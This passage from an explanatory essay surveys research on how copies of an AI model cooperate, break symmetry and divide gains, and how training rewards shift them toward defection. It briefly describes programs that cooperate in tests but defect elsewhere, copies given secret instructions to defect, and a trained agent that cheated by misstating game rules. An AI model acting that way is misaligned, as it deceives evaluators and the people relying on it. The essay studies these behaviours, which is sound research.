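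In Tennenholtz's setting, both programs run on a shared machine, so its operator can make sure they are the programs the players have read. The company in the opening case could do the same for its two runs. This check is harder when agents from different companies meet while running on their own computers. They could compare digital fingerprints (short codes calculated from a file's contents), but a match shows only that the two files are the same, not that either one is making the decision. One agent could let the other inspect its machine, but that might expose it to theft or attack, and a modified copy elsewhere could still take over. A neutral party could run both programs or certify what is running, but both agents would have to trust that party.

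Copies start with an advantage, because each can already experiment on a model with the same weights. But each also needs access to the other's prompt, its memory, and any outside software that could overrule it. A genuine copy with secret instructions to defect would pass a check of its weights.

Testing the other agent instead of reading its code has a similar weakness. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the only stable outcomes are the pure equilibria of the original game. For the two runs, that means mutual defection. Tests on sample cases allow such changes, because a program can cooperate in the tests and defect elsewhere. The tests deter cheating only if the program can't tell them from the real interaction.

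### Where capability helps

Exact copies that can verify each other's complete code gain little from extra capability, because they can compare files and cooperate. More intelligence helps mainly when the files differ, or when an agent has to predict a program it has never seen.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other only if their limit on proof length is high enough, and otherwise they defect. Raising the limit further doesn't make the pair any more cooperative, though it may let them recognise more complicated partners. In the ten-round game, by contrast, copies that can reason further ahead do worse.

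Simulation takes less insight but more computing power, because the agent has to be able to run its partner. A language model can easily run a short program. To run a copy of itself with the same prompt and memory, it needs access to the weights and as much computing power as the copy uses, plus more for each further simulation in the chain.

Capability may matter most for copies with different prompts, like the two runs in the opening case. CliqueBot would reject a partner over any difference. A run with an accurate model of itself could ignore that its copy has a different repair job, but take into account an instruction telling the copy to put its own user first. It could then cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, where a weaker run might wrongly reject or trust the copy.

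## Tasks in which identical agents must act differently or divide a gain

Making the same move can help copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but other tasks require the agents to make different moves or divide a gain. Copies can fail at either kind of task even when they are all willing to cooperate.

### Two doors

Suppose two runs of a model each choose one of two doors. Each earns 1 if they choose different doors and 0 if they choose the same one, so neither can gain at the other's expense. If they are exact copies and nothing in their decisions is random, they always choose the same door and earn 0. Better reasoning doesn't help, because any argument that leads one run to the left door leads the other there too.

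Tossing coins helps somewhat. If each run independently chooses the left door with probability *p*, they choose different doors with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 1/2, so the best shared policy is for each run to toss its own fair coin, which earns 1/2 on average.

To earn 1 every time, the runs need something that tells them apart. If one prompt contains the label "Player 1" and the other "Player 2", both runs can work out that Player 1 should go left. Being copies now helps, because they are likely to settle on the same rule. Getting identical agents to take different actions or roles in this way is called symmetry breaking.

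Random numbers can replace the label if the runs can exchange them. Each run draws its own number and shows it to the other, and the run with the higher number goes left. A single number sent to both runs would not work, because they would respond to it in the same way. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace the problem to Dana Angluin's 1980 proof that identical, unnamed processors can't break symmetry without randomness. When they trained simple learning programs on the two-door game, the programs that exchanged random numbers succeeded every time and the others about half the time. The numbers worked because they ranked the agents. In a simulated battle, agents given unstructured random noise instead of a ranking never won.

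Random choice helps less as the number of copies grows. If three copies choose at random among three doors, they all choose different doors 22% of the time. With five copies and five doors, this happens less than 4% of the time. Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma is a similar puzzle in which twenty rational thinkers may each send a telegram. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody wins. Thinkers who all reach the same definite answer get nothing, because either all of them send a telegram or none do. The best common policy is for each to send one with probability 1/20, but exactly one telegram then arrives only about 38% of the time.

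Machines already run into this problem. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two identical robots that must take different charging bays but always head for the same one of the two. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, mention a video of two Waymo cars that meet at a narrow passage and each try to give way. Giving way works well with a human driver who then goes, but two cars that both give way get stuck.

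### Labels that agents can use

A label helps only if the agents connect it to the task. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two runs of one model to collect eight targets within ten steps without communicating. In some tasks, a target counted only if exactly one run chose it, so the runs had to choose different targets. In others, it counted only if both chose it in the same step. The table shows the percentage of tasks the runs completed when the model always picked its most probable next word.

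| How the prompts named the two runs | Runs had to choose differently | Runs had to choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 0.7 | 100 |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Leader and Follower | 100 | 100 |

In all these tests, the prompt also instructed each run to work out from the situation whether the targets needed splitting or sharing, and then which part belonged to its own role. Without this guidance, the names didn't help. Runs called Leader and Follower completed none of the splitting tasks, because a run can't tell from the word "Leader" which targets are the leader's. Both runs went for the most conspicuous target, collided, revised their choice in the same way and collided again.

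Yuan and colleagues prove that two runs choosing independently, with the same probabilities, among eight targets will pick the same target at least one time in eight. Their chance of collecting everything in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. But the runs had ten steps, which leaves room for six collisions, and two runs that picked evenly at random among the remaining targets would finish within that limit about 98% of the time. Unlabelled runs with a lot of randomness in their choice of words finished only 11% of the splitting tasks, so they can't have been picking anything like evenly, and the random wording seldom changed which target a run thought was the obvious one.

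A self-model helps little when copies have to choose differently. If each run predicts that its copy will take the red ball and so takes the blue one, both predictions are wrong. When Yuan and colleagues had the runs predict each other, they were right more than 90% of the time in tasks where they had to choose alike, but only about 30% of the time where they had to choose differently.

Any difference that helps the copies choose different targets can also stop them from choosing the same target when they need to. With an ordinary prompt that named the runs Leader and Follower, they completed 41% of the splitting tasks and 97% of the joint ones when both saw the targets listed in the same order. When one saw the list reversed, they completed 95% of the splitting tasks and none of the joint ones, because each run took the first target on its own list. The guided runs still completed more than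 90% of both kinds, mostly by sorting the targets by name and working from the sorted list.

### Thirteen models against the Nash equilibrium

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies in a much wider range of games. They ran about 53,000 one-shot games with thirteen models, with no communication between players. Two of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, run on their developers' servers, and the other eleven are openly available, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers told each copy that the other players were the same model, showed it the payoffs and asked for a probability for each action.

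A score of 0 means the players together did as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, where "symmetric" means that all players use the same strategy. The best possible joint result scores 1 and the worst scores −1. In the two-door game, tossing separate coins is the symmetric equilibrium and scores 0. Always choosing different doors scores 1, and always choosing the same door scores −1. Under the payoffs used in the two runs with spare hours, mutual defection scores 0 and mutual cooperation scores 1.

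The two hosted models scored high in most types of two-player game. Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types, and GPT-5.6 scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. GPT-5.6 scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game about contributing to a common pot, and a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is best.

Some open models did nearly as well when the best result required both players to choose alike. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the common-pot game and in the stag hunt, where cooperating brings the largest gain but is risky if the other player doesn't. But in games where the players had to choose differently, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5. With two doors, a score of −0.5 would mean that both players chose the same door three quarters of the time, which is worse than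 tossing coins.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of any signal or player number that could break the tie. That can't fully explain them, because GPT-5.6 played the same games and scored at least 0.86 when the players had to act differently. Two copies that draw independently from the same probabilities can't score above 0 in the two-door game, so GPT-5.6 almost certainly used some difference between the two prompts. Each pair played as Player 1 and Player 2, and those labels may have been enough. If so, the open models also had labels they could have used but didn't, just as the runs called Leader and Follower didn't use theirs.

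Sinishaw and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the open models. Averaged over the two-player games, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored about the same as DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion (0.32 and 0.31). Within the Gemma 3 family, the largest model had the best average but was also among the worst when the players had to act differently. The gap between hosted and open models isn't good evidence about capability either. The researchers caution that the two groups ran on different systems and played different numbers of games, so they can't separate the models' ability from other differences between the providers.

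In further games, four to six copies formed two teams. DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B scored above 0 in most types of game when there were two actions to choose from, but with three actions nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type. For example, Gemma 4 e4B's score fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in a game that rewards the teams for spreading their choices in similar proportions. The main exception was a game in which both teams score only if each gets enough members to take a particular action. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 e4B still scored above 0.2 in that game with three actions. In the two-player games, increasing the number of actions to as many as ten made little difference.

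One possible reason is that a player with a single partner has to predict only one choice, while three teammates can divide themselves between two actions in four ways and among three actions in ten. The hosted models were too expensive to run on the team games, so it isn't known whether they would have done any better.

### Does it help to know that the partner is a copy?

Every model in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* was told that it was playing copies of itself, so the results can't show whether this information helped. Hayler and colleagues compared play in the same game with and without this information. In their Cat and Dog game, one run, called Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and another, called Bob, guesses which. Together they gain 10 if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob without giving anything up, by turning a light on or leaving it off, or she can give up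 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small, certain reward.

The runs already have different roles here, but they need to agree on a code. The light could just as well mean "cat" as "dog", so a run that doesn't know its partner's habits should remove the wall, which guarantees a total of 5. A model that always reads the light the same way could instead earn 10 with a copy.

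The models behaved as if they had such a habit, but most didn't. In the standard game, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical run, it did so only about 5% of the time, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw. Bob can learn nothing from a light that is always on, so if he guesses, the pair earns 0 on average. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, removed the wall in more than 95% of cases when they saw a dog in the standard game, but only about half the time when told that their partner was an identical run. Gemini 3 Pro more consistently used the light to mean "cat" and coordinated with itself even in the standard game, but this habit failed when it was paired with GPT-5.2, which treated "dog" as the natural meaning.

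Hayler and colleagues also tested a fragile bridge that collapses if both runs stay on it for more than one turn. One run has to cross while the other waits, but nothing in the task determines which should go first. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast runs let the bridge collapse or took too long in 14% of games. The researchers then added an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions and interchangeable roles. This eliminated the failures in Cat and Dog, where the players have a safe alternative to arbitrary roles. On the bridge, where the players have to adopt such roles, the instruction raised Grok's failure rate to 30% because each run waited for the other to go.

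Capability had mixed effects in these games. Qwen3-14B chose the safe policy in Cat and Dog, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly a trillion parameters, did much worse. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it in 74% of cases, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in no more than 11% however long it reasoned. By contrast, *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) credits greater general capability for the record results of agents that wrote programs to play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. Practice may explain some of the difference, because those agents could improve their programs by testing them in self-play, whereas the agents in Cat and Dog had only a description of the game.

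### Dividing a gain

A group of copies that has completed a task may have to share the proceeds. A coalition game models this by assigning each possible group of players a value, the total it could earn by itself and divide among its members in any way. The core is the set of divisions that give every group at least as much as it could earn alone, so no smaller group has a reason to leave.

For identical players, a group's value depends only on its size. Let *v*(*s*) be the value of a group of *s* copies, and let *n* be the total number of copies. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* uses a more general theorem to show that the core contains at least one division exactly when *v*(*n*)/*n* is at least as large as *v*(*s*)/*s* for every smaller *s*. Under this condition, no smaller group has a higher value per head than the full group.

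1. Suppose that value per head is highest in the full group. Give each copy an equal share, *v*(*n*)/*n*. A group of *s* copies then receives *s* × *v*(*n*)/*n*, which is at least *v*(*s*). No group can gain by leaving, so the equal division is in the core.
2. Suppose instead that some smaller size *s* has a higher value per head. Take any division at all, and pick out the *s* copies that receive the least. On average, they receive no more than *v*(*n*)/*n* each, so together they receive less than *v*(*s*). They could leave, earn *v*(*s*) and all be better off. This is true of every division, so the core is empty.

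Even a simple case can fail the test. Suppose that three runs share an hour of computing time worth 1, and any two of them can decide who gets it. One run alone is worth 0, while a group of two or three is worth 1. Value per head is 1/2 for a pair but only 1/3 for the full group, so the core is empty. To keep every pair from leaving, each pair would have to receive at least 1. Each run belongs to two of the three pairs, so the three shares would have to total at least 1.5, but there is only 1 to divide.

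The table shows how agreements among runs with self-centred goals could keep breaking down.

| Proposed division | Run A | Run B | Run C | Who can do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | A and B, by taking 1/2 each |
| A and B share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | B and C, by taking 0.6 and 0.4 |
| B and C share | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A and C, by taking 0.5 each |
| A and C share | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A and B, by taking 0.6 and 0.4 |

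The runs are identical and understand the game perfectly, but no way of dividing the gain is stable. Better bargaining skill would only help them sooner find the next profitable way to break away.

A very small shortfall in the full group's value can have the same effect. In an example from the lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, members of an expedition have found treasure, and it takes two people to carry each piece home. With an even number of people, everyone can have half a piece, and nobody gains by leaving. With 101 people, the group can carry only 50 pieces, or about 0.495 of a piece each. Two people who left together could have half a piece each, so the core is empty.

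Enforcement can restore stability in the three-run case. A pair that leaves an equal division gains 1/3 in total, so a penalty of 1/3 on the pair would remove the incentive to leave. Raising what the full group can earn from 1 to 1.5 would also work, because each run could then have 1/2. A developer could do either by changing the rules the runs work under, without making the runs more capable.

The core may also overstate the instability because, as Ray points out, it doesn't account for what happens after a group leaves. A and B gain by leaving with 1/2 each, but C can then tempt B away and leave A with nothing. If A foresees this, it may prefer to keep its 1/3. Ray considers the idea of a profitable breakaway questionable once players look several steps ahead, because it isn't clear which sequence of later moves they should expect.

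John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed a different test, which applies to a set of divisions. No group may have a reason to switch from one division in the set to another, and for every division outside the set, some group must have a reason to switch to one inside it. The set of three divisions in which two runs get 1/2 each and the third gets nothing passes this test. Moving from one of these divisions to another never benefits both runs in the new pair, since one of those runs already has 1/2. In any other division, at least two runs have less than 1/2 and could both gain by pairing up to take 1/2 each. But the test establishes only that some pair will share the hour. The three identical runs still have to determine which of them is left out, so they need to break symmetry before they can divide the hour this way.

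Matching reasoning could also lead the runs to accept equal shares. The core is defined on the assumption that two runs can leave while the third stays where it is. But if exact copies always decide alike, a run that considers looking for a partner should expect the other two to do the same. Each run then has a one in three chance of being left out, so it can expect 1/3 on average, the same as it gets from equal shares. A run that reasons evidentially therefore has no reason to reject equal shares, and any loss from bargaining would give it a reason to accept them. A causal reasoner would treat the other runs' choices as fixed and look for a partner anyway.

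### What shared goals leave unsolved

If all three runs share the goal of getting the most out of the hour, it doesn't matter to them who receives it. Every division of the same total is equally good, so no pair has a reason to leave, even though the value per head is still higher for a pair.

Even with a shared goal, identical agents may need a way to take different roles. Suppose that three runs have two jobs to do. One is worth 1 and needs at least two runs, while the other is worth 1/2 and needs only one. The best split is two runs on the larger job and one on the smaller, for a total of 1.5. Exact copies without labels or randomness all go to the same job, so they get at most 1. If each goes to the larger job with probability *p*, the expected total is 1/2 + 3*p*² − 2.5*p*³, which is highest, at 1.14, when *p* is 0.8. With the labels 1, 2 and 3, and a common rule that run 3 takes the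 smaller job, they get 1.5 every time.

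## What training and rewards teach an agent to do with its copies

Copies of a language model share one set of weights, so training that changes how one copy plays changes how they all play. Training might therefore teach the copies to cooperate, since they do better that way, but the result depends on whose payoff the developer scores and on what the training holds fixed when it compares one move with another.

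### One update on the payoff table

Reinforcement learning trains a model by updating its weights based on a reward. Each update makes attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model playing the game between two runs cooperates 90% of the time, and so does its copy. Cooperating scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average, and defecting scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The average over all attempts is 1.9, so the update makes defection more likely.

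The table compares this with two other set-ups. In one, the developer gives both runs the same random draws, so that they always make the same move. In the other, the runs draw separately but each receives the sum of both payoffs.

| Set-up | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Average | The update favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff, separate draws | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.9 | Defecting |
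| Own payoff, same draws | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | Cooperating |
| Sum of both payoffs, separate draws | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | Cooperating |

Suppose the update in the top row lowers the rate of cooperation from 90% to 89%. If the copy still cooperated 90% of the time, the model would now average 1.91. But the copy has the same weights, so it drops to 89% too, and both average 1.89. The next update is calculated the same way, starting from this slightly worse position. If training continues long enough, both runs always defect and get 1 each.

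This resembles the reasoning of a causal decision theorist, although decision theory isn't written into the algorithm. The algorithm reinforces whatever went with high scores among the attempts. When the two runs use separate draws, knowing one run's move doesn't help predict the other's once the 90% is fixed. The same algorithm teaches cooperation if the runs share their draws, because their moves then always match, but developers have little reason to tie the draws together in ordinary training.

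Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that if a learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and keeps trying every action, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if each action it takes is the best one available given that the policy stays in place. Against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma the learner can settle only on defection.

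The result is less discouraging for other games. One of Bell and colleagues' examples has the same structure as the two-door game, and its only ratifiable policy, choosing each door half the time, is also the best one. But some common learners almost always take the action they currently rate highest, so they can never settle on an even mixture.

The proof also doesn't rule out cooperation by a learner that never tries defecting. Such a learner doesn't find out that defecting would earn a higher reward, so it may keep cooperating, but only as long as it doesn't experiment.

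### The same model with two different rewards

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) made almost exactly the comparison needed to separate the effect of the reward from that of the model. They trained some versions of one small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on their own payoff and others on the sum of both players' payoffs, then paired each version with itself.

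In their game, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. At the start of each round, each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange messages and then say at the same time how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. They would do best by telling the truth about their hands and giving every coin to whoever values it more, which would earn each of them 50 a round on average.

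Agents trained on their own payoff learned to report their hands honestly but still ask for all the coins. With five coins each, a player gets 50 in a good round and 5 in a bad one, an average of 27.5. Agents trained on the sum of the players' payoffs averaged very close to 50.

| What training rewarded | Payoff against itself | Payoff against an agent trained on its own payoff | That agent's payoff |
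|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Own payoff, with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The middle row shows the drawback of rewarding the sum. These agents learned to be generous to every partner because every partner they met in training was generous too. They never had to learn to tell a copy from a stranger.

Advantage Alignment changes the learning update instead of the payoff. It makes moves that benefit the partner more likely when the learner has recently been doing well, and less likely when it has been doing badly. The agents learned something like tit for tat, though two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The method can't help in a one-shot game.

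Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three repeated games. Ordinary training on an agent's own payoff produced greedy play in all three games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models cooperated less after training than before. Repetition made a cooperative equilibrium possible, but the trained models didn't reach it.

The training partner also affects whether an agent learns to cooperate. An agent trained to maximise its own payoff against a fixed copy of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model, which was set to reason only briefly, accepted this. When the fixed partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of training led to cooperation, because cheating no longer increased the agent's payoff.

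### Training Kimi against its twin

The coin game is repeated, and nobody told the agents that they faced copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a forum post from August 2026, describes an experiment on one-shot games in which the model knew it faced a copy. The researchers wrote 32 prompts that each put Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a prisoner's dilemma with another instance that had the same weights and prompt. In one prompt, two market stalls each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. In another, both instances write a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

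Half the prompts used the two runs' payoffs with one point taken off each, so that defecting alone earned 2 and cooperating alone lost 1. The other half raised the payoff for defecting alone to 10. With that payoff, two instances following the same policy can do better by cooperating only some of the time. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 9*p* − 8*p*² points. This is highest when *p* is 9/16, at about 2.5 points, compared with 1 point if both always cooperate. These prompts therefore test something slightly different from whether copies should always cooperate.

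At each of 70 steps, Kimi answered every prompt sixteen times. An answer's score was the average points its move would earn against the other fifteen, and training reinforced answers according to how far they exceeded the group's average. The top row of the update table shows this set-up. The researchers did not train a second version on a joint score, so the experiment can't show how much a different reward would have changed the results.

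The published answers to the market-stall prompt illustrate the change. At the start of training, Kimi deliberated at length, concluded that an identical instance would do whatever it did, and held its price. Halfway through, it still held its price. At the end, it slashed the price and noted that the other instance would reason the same way and slash its price too.

The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory in general. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as it had been before training. Kimi also called cooperating with a twin irrational in eighteen of twenty answers, compared with none of twenty before training.

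On a set of 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory (EDT) to agreeing only with causal decision theory (CDT), and two moved the other way. Only three of those 24 questions were about a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, while others involved a being that predicts one's choice or a group of agents. Kimi's skill at decision-theory problems hardly changed, so a model can become less cooperative with its copies while staying about as capable.

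The change wasn't uniform, though, and the model's new attitude seems to depend a good deal on how one asks. LessWrong is a forum where many users think one should cooperate with a copy. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this dilemma, the trained model answered no all twenty times, and it usually concluded in its reasoning that cooperation is rational.

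The researchers are cautious about applying the result to commercial models. They chose a very simple setting and a design that would show the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train on games so similar to this one. In more ordinary tasks with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though the total amount of training could be far larger. Further training might also easily reverse the effect. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 of their answers. A commenter who helped to write the 130 questions thinks the leading models' attitudes suggest that companies have so far done little of the relevant training.

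Readers disagreed about whether the training had failed. One called the result "brain damage" because Kimi's average score fell as training went on. Others replied that the final model would outscore the original against any fixed opponent, which is what this kind of algorithm improves. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether the training failed depends on what the developer wanted. A developer who runs many copies of one model together would presumably want the higher average.

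The post also considers a defence in which a developer tells the model to follow whichever policy it would want all its instances to follow. With the original payoffs, the model would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reinforce. But if defecting alone earned 4 points, the best common policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. The model would then sometimes defect and score above average, and training would again push it towards defection. A random number from outside the model could prevent this, since the model would no longer have to randomise its choices itself.

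### Clones with one reward

A company that uses copies as a team has reason to score them together. In *General learned delegation by clones*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to hand parts of a problem to clones of itself. In their method, SELFCEST, one run, called the root, receives the whole problem. It can start clones with the same weights, give each a narrow task, and combine their short replies. The team receives 1 point if the root's final answer is correct, minus penalties if the root or the longest-running clone writes too much. Training then uses this one score to reinforce or discourage what the root and its clones did.

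A shared score gives a clone no reason to hold back effort, but it is a poor measure of each clone's work. In one illustration, one clone multiplies two numbers correctly while another gets a sum wrong. The final answer is wrong, so training discourages what both clones did. A clone that gets stuck in a loop can still receive credit if the root agent recovers and answers correctly.

Li and colleagues found that training worked only if they excluded clones that returned no readable answer. In eight attempts without this filter, five models ended up worse than before training and the other three were very unstable. A filter meant to keep only the clones whose answers the root had used also did badly, because the root sometimes produced the same text by coincidence.

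With the simpler filter, the model learned to divide its work. Early in training, the root sometimes gave five clones overlapping parts of one calculation, but it later stopped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of tokens (pieces of text) used per problem in brackets.

| Task | Original model | After training with clones |
|---|---|---|
| Long arithmetic | 68 (2,028) | 83 (1,705) |
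| Hard competition problems (MATH) | 50 (1,124) | 57 (932) |
| Harder competition problems (AIME) | 47 (3,928) | 47 (1,850) |
| Questions across documents (2WikiMultiHopQA) | 65 (1,214) | 70 (644) |
| Questions across documents (MuSiQue) | 35 (2,417) | 51 (810) |

On AIME, the clones made answers cheaper but no more accurate. A version of the same model that reasons at length scores 81% on the test but costs much more.

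These gains show that a joint reward can make copies better at working together, but they are weak evidence that copies become more willing to cooperate, because no clone had a payoff of its own to give up. The root and its clones also received different instructions, so they didn't have to work out for themselves how to take different roles. The experiments didn't test helpers with different weights, which might have done just as well.

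According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to direct up to 100 sub-agents. The reward combines performance, working in parallel and finishing tasks. A separate measure of progress discourages the model from starting sub-agents that only appear to speed up the work. Commercial training of this sort probably pushes agents towards helping their team, although the public documents don't describe the training in full.

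### Learning to cooperate only with similar partners

Neither of the simple rewards teaches an agent to cooperate with its copies and defect against everyone else. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tested whether simple learners could find such a rule on their own. Each player was a small neural network that received a noisy measure of how differently the two networks behaved. Each could cooperate to any degree, and payoffs ranged from about −5 for mutual defection to −1 for full cooperation. The researchers trained one network to do better against the other while holding the other fixed, then switched their roles, and repeated this many times.

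Starting from random settings, the networks averaged −5.26 over 26 attempts and almost never learned to cooperate. If one network already cooperates with similar networks and defects against others, the other's best reply is to adopt the same rule. The best reply to any other rule is to defect, so neither network gains by adopting the cooperative rule first, and neither is likely to find it by chance.

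The researchers solved this by first training each network to raise the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. The copy changed whenever the network did, so this training accounted for the effect that ordinary updates leave out. Afterwards, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

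The pairs cooperated almost fully just after the practice but quickly lost some of that cooperation when they began to train against each other. The practice may also be too easy, because random networks are so unlike a copy that an agent can learn to tell the two apart without learning to recognise a competent opponent that would exploit it. In many games, the best reply to a random opponent also does badly against a rational one.

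### Which kinds of optimisation favour cooperation

A developer can also choose something between scoring each run alone and scoring the pair as a whole, by rewarding each run with its own payoff plus *w* times the other's. Updates then favour cooperation whenever *w* is above 1/2, just as a run gives its hour away if it values the other's bugs more than half as much as its own. Training can therefore favour cooperation instead of defection even when the partner's payoff counts for less than the run's own, but the model will then tend to help exploiters as well.

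Training can also reward the choice itself instead of the points that follow from it. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) examines agents that act to win an overseer's approval. An overseer that reasons evidentially would reward an agent for cooperating with its exact copy. The agent's behaviour would then reflect the overseer's decision theory, and training it harder would make it follow that theory more closely.

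Selection between models can also favour cooperation, as in Shulman's argument about emulations. Suppose a developer has one version that cooperates 90% of the time and another that cooperates 10% of the time. If each plays only its own copies, the more cooperative version gets an average payoff of 1.9 and the other gets 1.1, so the developer keeps the more cooperative one. If the versions play each other, the more cooperative version averages 0.3 and the other 2.7, so the developer keeps the less cooperative one. Commenters on the Kimi post asked whether selection between models would outweigh the pressure within each one, and nobody had an answer. The pressure within a model acts at every update, while a developer chooses between finished models far less often. Selection would therefore probably need large differences in performance to outweigh it.

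In one-shot dilemmas, training pushes copies towards defection when it scores each on its own payoff and holds the other's behaviour fixed. It pushes them towards cooperation when they share enough of the reward, or when it compares actions while letting the other copy's behaviour change too. More training of either kind strengthens the tendency that the reward already favours. If the company in the opening case trains its model on repair jobs scored one at a time, a better optimised model will be more likely to keep its spare hour, even if it understands that its copy will do the same.

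## Whether stronger models cooperate more with their copies

Developers publish little about the rewards they train on, so it is hard to predict how a model will treat its copy from how it was trained. Researchers have instead had weaker and stronger models play the same games. But in most of these comparisons the other player is a fixed program or a different model, and in the few that use copies, a model seldom has anything to lose by cooperating.

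### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three games in which players contribute to a common pot. These ten games usually last ten rounds, and the players are told the number of rounds and shown every earlier move. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves by models from three of the developers.

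| Developer | Small models, oldest first | Large models, oldest first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 39.8 | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5; Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |

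Anthropic's large models cooperate much more than its small one. OpenAI's small models cooperate less with each generation, down to 1.5% for the tiny GPT-5 Nano, and cooperation only partly recovers in GPT-5.4. Google's small models have become more cooperative. Each company's models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the opposite trends.

Affonso found that a model's developer accounts for more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason at length. The models differed far less in games of competition and coordination. Affonso suspects that models all learn strategic skill from similar texts, while each company's later training shapes how cooperative they are, but the data can't establish the cause.

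The rise in cooperation from Anthropic's small model to its large ones is also partly due to the study's design. The sixteen mostly small models played each other, their own copies, and fixed programs such as tit for tat, while the nine large models played only the fixed programs, once in each game. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku 4.5's. Both models mostly copied their partner's previous move. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, while Haiku's figures were 68.5% and 5.1%. If their partners had cooperated exactly half the time, these rates imply that Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku about 37%, reducing the gap between them from 32 points to 12.

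That correction probably goes too far. A program like tit for tat cooperates more with a player that cooperates, so some of the cooperation Opus received was a response to its own. The trends among OpenAI's and Google's small models are more reliable because those models faced the same set of partners. After a partner cooperated, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 11%. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 13% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Gemini 3 Flash.

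### What the copies did

Sixteen models played both their copies and other models. Most cooperated about as much with copies as with others, or more. Affonso plots this comparison but does not give the exact rates. The prompts described the partner only as "another player", so the models had no reason to think they were facing themselves.

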